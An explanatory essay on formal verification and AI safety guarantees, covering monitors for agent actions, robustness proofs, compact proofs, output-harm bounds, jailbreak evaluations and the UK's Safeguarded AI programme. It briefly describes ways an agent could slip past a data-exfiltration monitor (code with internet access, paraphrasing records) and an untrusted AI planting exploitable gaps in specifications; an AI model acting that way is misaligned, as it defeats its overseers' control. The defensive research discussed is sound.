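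Suppose a policy grants parental leave after 12 months of service, and a chatbot tells someone with seven months that they qualify. The rule translates to "eligible ⇒ months ≥ 12", and the conversation to "months = 7" and "eligible". These cannot all be true, so a solver would find that the answer contradicts the policy. But if the translator misread the length of service as 12 months, the solver would reason correctly from the wrong input and find no contradiction.

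AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. According to the documentation, however, a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's own example, the service might mark the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" as valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to decide whether to block an answer.

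AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports "up to 99%" accuracy at detecting correct responses, which is the vendor's own best-case figure. AWS added tools for improving policies in June 2026, and its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results depends on how well a customer has defined the policy.

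*VeriCoT* (2025) applies a similar method to a language model's reasoning. It translates each step into SMT-LIB and checks it for logical consistency. If the existing variables can't express a step, the program adds new ones and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, it marks the step as untranslatable. Marking the step is safer than forcing a poor translation, but it leaves that step unchecked.

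### What the guarantee covers

A monitor that blocks actions guarantees that every sequence of actions it lets through satisfies the formula. This follows by induction, as for an invariant, because the monitor allows only steps that keep the formula true. Since the guarantee concerns only the actions, it holds even if the model makes mistakes or an attacker has manipulated it. The code that updates the bits is also short enough to verify with the methods for ordinary programs, while nobody can verify the language model this way.

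The guarantee holds only if each proposition is true exactly when the event it describes occurs. A function that detects file deletion by searching for os.system("rm") misses files deleted with os.remove. The monitor must also cover every route by which the agent can send data out. If it checks only the email tool but the agent can run code with internet access, the agent can send records without triggering send(r).

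The agent might also read record 42 and retype its contents in an ordinary email. Recognising a paraphrase requires judgement, and a language model that supplied it could be wrong. An over-approximation avoids the problem. Let read(r) mean that the agent opens record r, and out that it sends anything at all outside the company. For each record r, the monitor then enforces

H(out ⇒ (P read(r) ⇒ P approve(r)))

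Once the agent has read a record, it can send nothing outside until someone approves that record. The monitor needs two bits per record and doesn't have to judge content. The rule covers paraphrases as long as the agent can get the contents only through read(r), so files that the agent writes after reading a record need the same protection as the record. However, the monitor also blocks harmless messages, such as an email booking a restaurant table.

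## What can be proved when the property has no formal definition?

The monitor could enforce its last rule because "sends something outside the company" has a definition that a program can check. There is no such definition for "this picture shows a dog". Bollig notes that an animal classifier is presumably correct if it recognises dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but that it is extremely hard to state exactly when a picture shows a dog. With such a definition, the network would probably be unnecessary.

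Engineers therefore prove a substitute property that they can define formally and hope is close enough to the original. A solver can check the proof, but not whether the substitute is a good one. Users have to trust someone's judgement on that, and whose judgement they trust depends on which substitute was chosen.

### The missing step from numbers to dogs

A trained network is an exact function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, but that function doesn't specify what the numbers represent. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the connection between numbers and objects with two more functions. The function e turns an object into the network's input, and u turns the network's output into an answer. For a dog classifier, e includes the light, the camera and the resizing of the photograph, while u returns the label with the highest score, such as "dog". Training is supposed to make the combination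 of e, the network and u approximate an unknown function from objects to correct answers.

A proof about a program that uses the network then has three parts:

- The network has a certain property of numbers.
- Any network with that property, combined with e and u, has a certain property of objects.
- If the combination has that property of objects, the whole program meets its requirement.

A solver handles the first part, but the second needs a formula for e. For the ACAS Xu networks, the software's share of e is one subtraction and one division per measurement, so a compiler can do the conversion. For photographs, e would have to describe how every dog looks in every pose and lighting condition. Nobody has such a formula, so the second part can't currently be proved, even with a strong proof of the first.

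### Robustness and human labels

Local robustness does not need e because it only compares one list of numbers with others nearby. Cordeiro and colleagues class it as a geometric property, which does not depend on what the data mean. It can therefore hold around a misclassified image. The usual remedy is to start from an image that a person has labelled "dog" and require the network to classify every image within distance ε as "dog". The person's label replaces the definition for the original image and is then extended to its neighbours. Users have to trust the person who labelled the image and the assumption that every image within ε shows the same thing.

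This assumption fails if ε is too large. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each pixel may change by up to 0.5. Any image can then become uniformly grey, so a network proved robust at this distance around every image must give them all the same label as the grey one, which makes it useless as a classifier.

A small ε leaves out changes that don't matter to a person. If a photograph of a black dog against a white wall is shifted one pixel to the left, it still shows the dog, but some pixels along the dog's outline change by almost 1, so no useful ε covers the shift. Better solvers won't fix this, because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of difference in meaning.

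Some researchers require robustness for all inputs instead of only those near labelled images. Taken literally, this allows only one label on a connected set of inputs, as did the broader version of robustness above. Cordeiro and colleagues mention confidence-based robustness, which lets a small perturbation change the label only if the input is close to the boundary between two classes. This makes the requirement usable for real classifiers, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are right, since a network may assign high confidence to a wrong label.

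### A second model as the specification

Another network can also take the place of the definition. The simplest choice is a reference network that people already trust, and the property to prove is then equivalence, as described earlier. The proof provides no new evidence that the reference network is right. If it mislabels 5% of the photographs in a region, an equivalent network mislabels the same photographs.

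A generative model can replace e. Suppose a network G turns five numbers z into a picture of a dog, and changing these numbers changes the pose and the lighting. The property becomes

for all z in a box Z: class(f(G(z))) = dog

If G is a feed-forward network, then G followed by the classifier f is one too, so a solver can treat the pair like any other network. The region now includes changes of pose that no small ε would cover. But the proof covers only pictures that G can produce, so it leaves out dogs in raincoats if G never produces one. G may also produce a shapeless blur for some z, and the solver may return that z as a counterexample even though the classifier made no mistake. Users have to trust that G produces dogs and that these include the dogs the classifier will be given, because neither claim has a formula.

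Vision-language models, which learn from images with captions, let engineers use words in a specification. They turn pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length, so an engineer can calculate how well a picture matches "fur" or "wheels". A specification might say that whenever a picture matches "wheels" better than "fur", the classifier must not answer "dog". This is easy to read and has an exact meaning, but "fur" means whatever the vision-language model computes for that word. A proof shows that the classifier and the vision-language model agree in the stated way, and they may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar photographs.

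### Looking for the concept inside the network

A concept with no formal definition may still have a counterpart in the network's activations. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of harmful and harmless responses to a prompt, averages a language model's activations over each group, and uses these averages to find a direction associated with harm. If the averages were (3, 1) for harmful responses and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate.

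An engineer could turn this into a specification, such as requiring the first coordinate to stay below 2, and VNN-LIB 2.0 allows queries about hidden values. But the direction's meaning comes entirely from the examples, and a new kind of harmful response might not lie along it. Nazeri and colleagues acknowledge that such directions have no formal guarantees. They use theirs only to guide a search, and the bounds they compute remain correct even if the direction is wrong.

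Another approach is to prove that an explanation of the network is correct. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network has learned, often by looking for a circuit, the part of the network responsible for a certain behaviour. They usually test a proposed circuit on samples. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full model on a continuous region of inputs. They can also prove that the agreement holds under a continuous range of changes to the values patched into the network, and that the circuit is minimal in one of several senses. These proofs use the full model as the specification, so a faithful circuit will reproduce the model's errors, such as mistaking wolves for dogs.

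### Proofs of accuracy from an explanation

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about how often the network is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove statements of the form "the average score over this distribution of labelled inputs is at least b". For a task like recognising dogs, the labels and the distribution would replace the missing definition, and users would have to trust the people who chose them. The experiments use a task that has an exact definition, finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so they test the method of proof but not how well labels and a distribution can replace a definition.

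The team trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, and examined how they worked. The last position attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input contains one 30 and three 25s, the 30 gets more than 99% of the attention, but if the 25s are replaced with 29s, it gets only about 53%.

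There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or 16,777,216, so a computer can run the network on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. To show that the network is right on (5, 9, 30, 12), we only need to check inputs that contain 30, end in 12 and have at most one other value, either 5 or 9. That leaves at most 64³ combinations of three values, about 262,000, with a few variants of each. If any of the simpler inputs fails, the proof counts the original input as an error, even though the network may get it right.

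Still shorter proofs consider only two values at a time and add up the worst cases. This loses information in the same way as interval bounds do, because the separate worst cases may need different values of a variable they share. Gross and colleagues recover part of the loss by moving the average effect of that variable from one part of the sum to the other before working out the worst cases. The table shows what some of their 102 proof strategies achieved on average:

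| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Three values at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two values at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving the averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two values at a time, with further simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the operations by only a factor of 16 and loses another 25 points, because the explanation doesn't exactly match the real weights. The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible. For example, the matrix that determines attention is dominated by one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. But this matrix is a product of four others. If the proof simplifies each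 of them separately, the worst-case errors combine into a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guarantees almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice, which would be a serious obstacle for larger networks.

### Later work on compact proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a third and wrote a verifier that uses it to build an idealised network. The verifier calculates how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network and how much the real network's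 scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 5 and no score differs by more than 2, the correct answer leads by at least 1 in the real network.

The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, and computing this guarantee was three times faster than running every pair. The team found no useful bound with the earlier explanations alone. For the remaining 55%, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the verifier may be too crude.

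Nobody has to trust the explanation, because Wu and colleagues require the verifier to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives. A false explanation can only make the bound worse. The explanation has the same role as the multipliers in a Farkas certificate, which help a checker but can't make it accept a false claim.

These two studies left out or simplified parts of larger models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) added a formal proof of how a ReLU layer contributes to addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Earlier explanations had treated that layer as a black box. Each of these proofs also took people a lot of work and covered only one kind of model and one task.

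*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations in many layers from one list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. The proof replaces the activations with their reconstructions and bounds the error layer by layer. This bound can grow quickly. If each layer can double the existing error and add up to 0.1 of its own, the bound after ten layers is 102.3.

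Part of each layer's error arises because features interact. If two features contribute 2 and −3 to a neuron, ReLU returns 0 for their sum, but applying it to each separately gives 2 + 0 = 2. The team therefore trained crosscoders on a small story-writing language model, with a penalty on such interactions. The largest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 80%, while the reconstruction error grew by about 20%. The procedure still gives useful bounds only within single feed-forward layers, not for a full model. If it did work for a full model, it would prove that the model predicts its training text well, so the specification would be that text, including any falsehoods in it.

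### Bounds on what a language model writes

For language models, a more practical substitute for a formal definition is an oracle that judges the output. Nazeri and colleagues allow the oracle to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or human moderators. The probability that the model gives a response the oracle rejects has an exact value, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

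Sampling gives a rough estimate of the probability that a response will be rejected. If 1,000 responses to a prompt all pass, the standard Clopper–Pearson interval puts that probability below about 0.53% with 99% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 5.3 million samples, all passing. The interval's lower limit stays at zero as long as no sample fails.

The alternative is to add up probabilities along the tree of possible responses. Suppose the model's first token is "No" with probability 0.90 and "Yes" with probability 0.06. After "No" it stops with probability 0.8, and after "Yes" with probability 0.5. The complete response "No" has probability 0.72, and "Yes" has 0.03. If the oracle accepts the first and rejects the second, the chance of an acceptable response is at least 0.72 and at most 0.97. These limits are certain, unlike those of a confidence interval,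 and the gap of 0.25 between them is the total probability of the responses that nobody has examined yet.

Nazeri and colleagues compute only the lower limit on harm, here 0.03, and use the direction described earlier to find harmful branches quickly. They assume that if the beginning of a response is harmful, the whole response is too. This assumption is convenient for the search but not always true, since a response may quote an insult to condemn it.

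*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both limits. Its program always examines the most probable unresolved branch next, and the paper proves that no other order reaches a given level of detail with fewer runs of the model. A prompt is called risky if the chance of an acceptable response is certainly below 90%, safe if it is certainly at least 90%, and open otherwise. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Each prompt paired a request from a safety benchmark with a system prompt written to provoke bad behaviour. The oracle for toxic language is a classifier called Detoxify. For insecure code it is a set of pattern-matching rules, because code security is undecidable in general.

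| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The program took about two minutes per prompt. On toxicity, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier based on sampling, with less than a quarter of the model runs. This is progress for models of this size, which are far too large for the solvers described earlier. But the responses were at most 32 tokens long, or roughly two sentences, and the number of branches grows quickly with length. The results also hold only for sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities, which the method needs access to.

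The certificates concern Detoxify's scores and the code rules, so users have to trust these to recognise toxicity and insecure code. An oracle can also be very narrow. In a third task, the oracle rejects responses that contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the bankrupt company Enron, so it would accept an address with "at" and "dot" spelled out. To bound real harm, a developer would also need to know how often the oracle accepts harmful responses from this particular model, which people can estimate only by reading samples. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same oracles. That is a fair defence against someone who prefers benchmarks, but the certificates still bound only the oracle's results, which may differ from the actual harm.

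Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable substitute for checking its answers. In the same study, two models wrote out their reasoning before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the rules, the answer was still certified risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other.

### From one prompt to many

A certificate for one prompt doesn't cover a rewording of it. To draw conclusions about many prompts, researchers choose a distribution, draw prompts from it and check each one. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a larger set, in which each prompt pairs a request with an adversarial system prompt. For the email task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the pairs are risky for each model. Their introduction gives this bound for all three tasks, but the detailed results show lower bounds for some models on the other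 two, down to 14% for toxicity with Qwen3-4B.

*Lumos* (2025) reports lower and upper limits on the proportion of safe responses to ten prompts, each combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. For Qwen3-4B, the proportion was at most 21% on three prompts. On most of the others, the lower limit was at least 75% and the upper limit was 100%. No lower limit exceeded 79%, probably because 50 samples are too few to support a higher one at the confidence level used. For Llama-3.2-3B, some lower limits were much lower without jailbreaks than with them. On one prompt, the lower limit was 8% without jailbreaks and 68% with them, but the upper limit was 100% both times, so this doesn't show that jailbreaks made the model safer.

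Here the distribution replaces "every prompt a user might write", and users of the certificate have to trust that the distribution resembles what people will type. An attacker chooses prompts deliberately and can keep trying. If 1% of the prompts in a distribution are risky, even someone who tries 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one risky prompt.

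## Could such proofs show that an advanced AI system is safe?

An attacker can always look for a prompt that testers missed. Some researchers therefore want a mathematical guarantee that an advanced AI system won't cause harm, even if it is more capable than the people overseeing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches to providing such a guarantee. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

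### World model, specification and verifier

Most proofs about neural networks relate inputs to outputs. Whether an output does harm depends on what happens afterwards, so the proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

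The guarantee may be a proof or a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that limit if it converges as computing time grows.

The verifier may check the AI system itself or only its outputs. Suppose an AI system plans the releases from a reservoir that holds 90 million litres and overflows above 100 million. According to the world model, at most 3 million litres flow in each hour. The system proposes to release 2 million litres an hour for ten hours. In the worst case the volume rises by 1 million litres an hour and ends at exactly 100 million, so the plan passes. The check is the same whether a person or a model with a trillion parameters proposed the plan.

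People are harder to model than water, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring safety in every case. If the reservoir's operator might forget one release, the volume could reach 102 million litres and the plan would fail. A plan to release 2.5 million litres an hour would still pass, because the volume would reach at most 97.5 million. But if the operator might forget every release, the volume could reach 120 million under any plan, so the verifier would have to reject them all.

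The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests and automated attacks in the lower half. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can stop at any time and calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered. Level 9 is a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

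The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% for the same number of steps requires an ε of about 0.00001.

Someone has to estimate ε from experience, which can mislead if it comes only from ordinary plans. If the reservoir model overstates the flow through one rusted gate, a system that searches for the cheapest plan may pick that gate repeatedly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem for specifications. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a powerful system optimises for the substitute.

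### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and a cheap, simple device can check a proof no matter who wrote it.

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, George Necula's 1998 proposal that software come with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. They want secure hardware that will not operate without such a proof. Data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

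They expect that the most powerful programs deployed this way will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, and AI systems would then rewrite them as ordinary code and prove the code correct. People would keep control of the specification.

If the proof checker is correct, no AI system can get it to accept an invalid proof. But a valid proof can still have a false conclusion if one of its assumptions is false. For example, the proof for the reservoir plan is valid, but the reservoir will overflow if 4 million litres an hour flow in, which is more than the proof assumes.

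### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led the programme at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that the most capable AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a layer of formal checks. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also lists 22 theory projects, on topics such as languages for world models and certificates for temporal logic.

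ARIA then changed the plan twice. It had set aside £18 million for an organisation to develop the machine-learning side of the gatekeeper, but stopped the selection before choosing one. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI systems had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities would probably arrive without ARIA's money. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

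According to the website of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, the agency is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Work on open-source tools for modelling and proof continues, and the programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA originally aimed to provide guarantees about advanced AI, but it now mainly uses such AI to verify other software. This change is weak evidence about whether the gatekeeper it first planned was technically possible, because ARIA cancelled that strand before any team had a contract to build one. As a result, nobody in the programme has shown such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

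### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Proofs apply to symbols, and critics doubt that anyone can describe the physical and social world in symbols accurately enough for a strong proof. The DNA machines are the most debated example. Proving that an arbitrary sequence is safe for humans would require a model of everything it might do in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate data about its starting point. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that must be observed.

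Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, the DNA proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The social world may be even harder, because whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on who repeats it, where and to whom.

Defenders reply that many useful claims are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If a machine compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences, engineers can prove that its program never accepts a sequence on the list. That proof needs no model of the human body, but it doesn't cover a new pathogen missing from the list, or a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments from two machines and joins them.

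Narrow proofs of this kind have worked in practice. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers failed to break it. The proofs covered only the software, so they could not guarantee that the helicopter would survive a storm.

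Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's own model may also be unreadable, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

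Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds answers that someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people studied the threats directly and asked why each would or wouldn't cause harm. For a reservoir or a vehicle, writing the model down seems worth the effort, since engineers can measure the inflow or the wind and notice when an assumption fails. His objection is much stronger for a chatbot, because nobody has a comparable model of its effects on society.

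### Billions of weights

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that model weights are intractable to reason about. He says that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal tools can usefully verify, and the competition results support this. He considers proofs irrelevant if they treat a computer's numbers as real numbers. That is too strong for ordinarily trained networks with 32-bit numbers, where rounding rarely matters. However, language models commonly use 16-bit numbers, for which Murray's method certified nothing.

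The usual answer is to design the system so that the proof doesn't depend on the weights. Take the vehicle from the control example, whose position x changes to x + u + d, where u is the steering correction and the wind d is at most 0.4 metres in either direction. Let a network of any size propose u, and put a small program after it:

- If x + u lies within 0.6 metres of the centre, the program uses the network's u.
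- Otherwise, it uses u = −0.5x.

If the vehicle is at most 1 metre from the centre, its next position is at most 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 metre away in the first case and at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 metres away in the second. The vehicle therefore never leaves its lane, whatever the network does. Ammann's thesis includes designs of this type, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, among the programme's possible applications.

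The program needs the position x as an input, though. If a second network estimates x from camera images, the proof has to assume a limit on that network's error. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we can define a safe distance for a whole car even when we can't define a correct pedestrian detector. That makes the specification easier to write, but a proof still needs some assumption about how often the detector misses a pedestrian.

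Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid having to verify a neural network's weights by replacing the network with verified code. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using networks for those tasks and the risks would remain. He also thinks restricting AI to being a passive tool is unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out each answer automatically.

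To deal with such users, Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that would run only approved programs. This works only if every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware has to take part, so they call for global standards. No proof can produce the political agreement those standards require, and Ammann now considers even agreement on gatekeepers less likely than in 2024.

### Rice's theorem

If safety were undecidable, better models and faster solvers might seem pointless. The argument that it is undecidable usually relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs a password" is both.

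The proof uses Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M halts on w. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether a program answers "yes" to every input. For any M and w, we can write a new program that ignores its input, runs M on w and then answers "yes". This program answers "yes" to every input if M halts on w, and otherwise never answers. The supposed algorithm could therefore decide whether M halts on w, which is impossible. The proof for other properties changes only the last step of the new program.

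As with recurrent networks, a property that is undecidable for a whole class of programs can still be provable for particular ones. Programmers can make such proofs easier by restricting what they write. For example, a program always halts if every loop has a fixed number of repetitions and there is no other way to repeat a step.

Some programs have properties that cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. Developers of a safety-critical system can avoid such programs, and a regulator can refuse any program submitted without a proof of safety, so nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

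### Sound, complete and fast

In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and fast at once. An AI system counts as aligned here if it scores high enough on some exactly defined measure of its behaviour over all inputs. A complete procedure certifies every aligned system, and a fast one runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

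A verification procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. One that rejects every system is sound and fast, and one that approves every system is complete and fast. Agarwal's examples are more useful: exact solvers such as Reluplex are sound and complete but slow, while bound propagation is sound and fast but incomplete.

The result rests on two arguments. The first combines Rice's theorem with the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have a fixed context and finite precision. For these models, the argument therefore relies on NP-hardness, which rules out such a procedure only if NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm.

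The second argument is supposed to hold even if they have one. A fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, so an aligned and a misaligned system may give the same answers to all its queries. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number x from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. It is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 give the same output unless x is between those thresholds, so queries outside that narrow range cannot distinguish them.

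But θ is the classifier's only parameter, and a verifier that reads it and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast. A single query at x = 0.05 also distinguishes the two classifiers. The argument applies only to verifiers that are limited to querying a system and have no information about which inputs to test, so it doesn't cover the solvers for neural networks, which read the weights.

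Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLU neurons. The property to be proved was that the output is at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds proved this for a smaller square with 49% of the area but failed for the whole square. Agarwal treats the failure as confirmation of the second argument. However, the neurons' 32 boundary lines cut the plane into at most 529 pieces, so an exact solver could easily settle the question. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false, in which case no sound verifier could prove it.

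The part of the result that stands still implies that if a regulator insists on a sound and fast check, some safe systems will fail it. Developers would have to build systems that pass, as they already do with certified training for small image classifiers. Whether a highly capable AI system could pass a demanding check is an open engineering question that the theorem doesn't resolve.

### When AI systems write the proofs

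Formal verification has remained rare because proofs take so much work. Ammann's letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying it took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

AI systems are reducing the effort this work takes. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, on which models without special training produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The benchmark supplied the specifications, but a real project would have to write its own first. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

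Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote such a proof, because a separate program can check it, as with a solver's certificates. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple adds that a checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. Ammann suggests verifying the proof checkers themselves.

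Making proofs easier to produce doesn't ensure that they prove the right property. The property proved for zlib is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A "compression" program that returns every file unchanged also satisfies it. To exclude such a program, someone would have to notice the gap and add a requirement about the compressed file's format or size. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to check these most carefully.

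AI systems can help with that work too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to propose and criticise specifications, and to find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. But Newcomb and Ochoa found that models still mistranslate many requirements. A system that people don't fully trust might also propose a specification with a gap that it could later exploit. Ammann's thesis acknowledges that the programme still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

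Making proofs easier to find helps most when the specification is short and the system is ordinary software. It doesn't provide a missing model of the human body or a definition of harm, and it doesn't help if a neural network has no short proof. A sandbox, the software that isolates an AI agent from other computers, is a more promising target. Engineers could specify exactly that the agent can send data out only through one channel, and an AI system might find a proof that the sandbox enforces this. But if the agent is allowed to write to people through that channel, the proof doesn't cover what they do after reading its messages.
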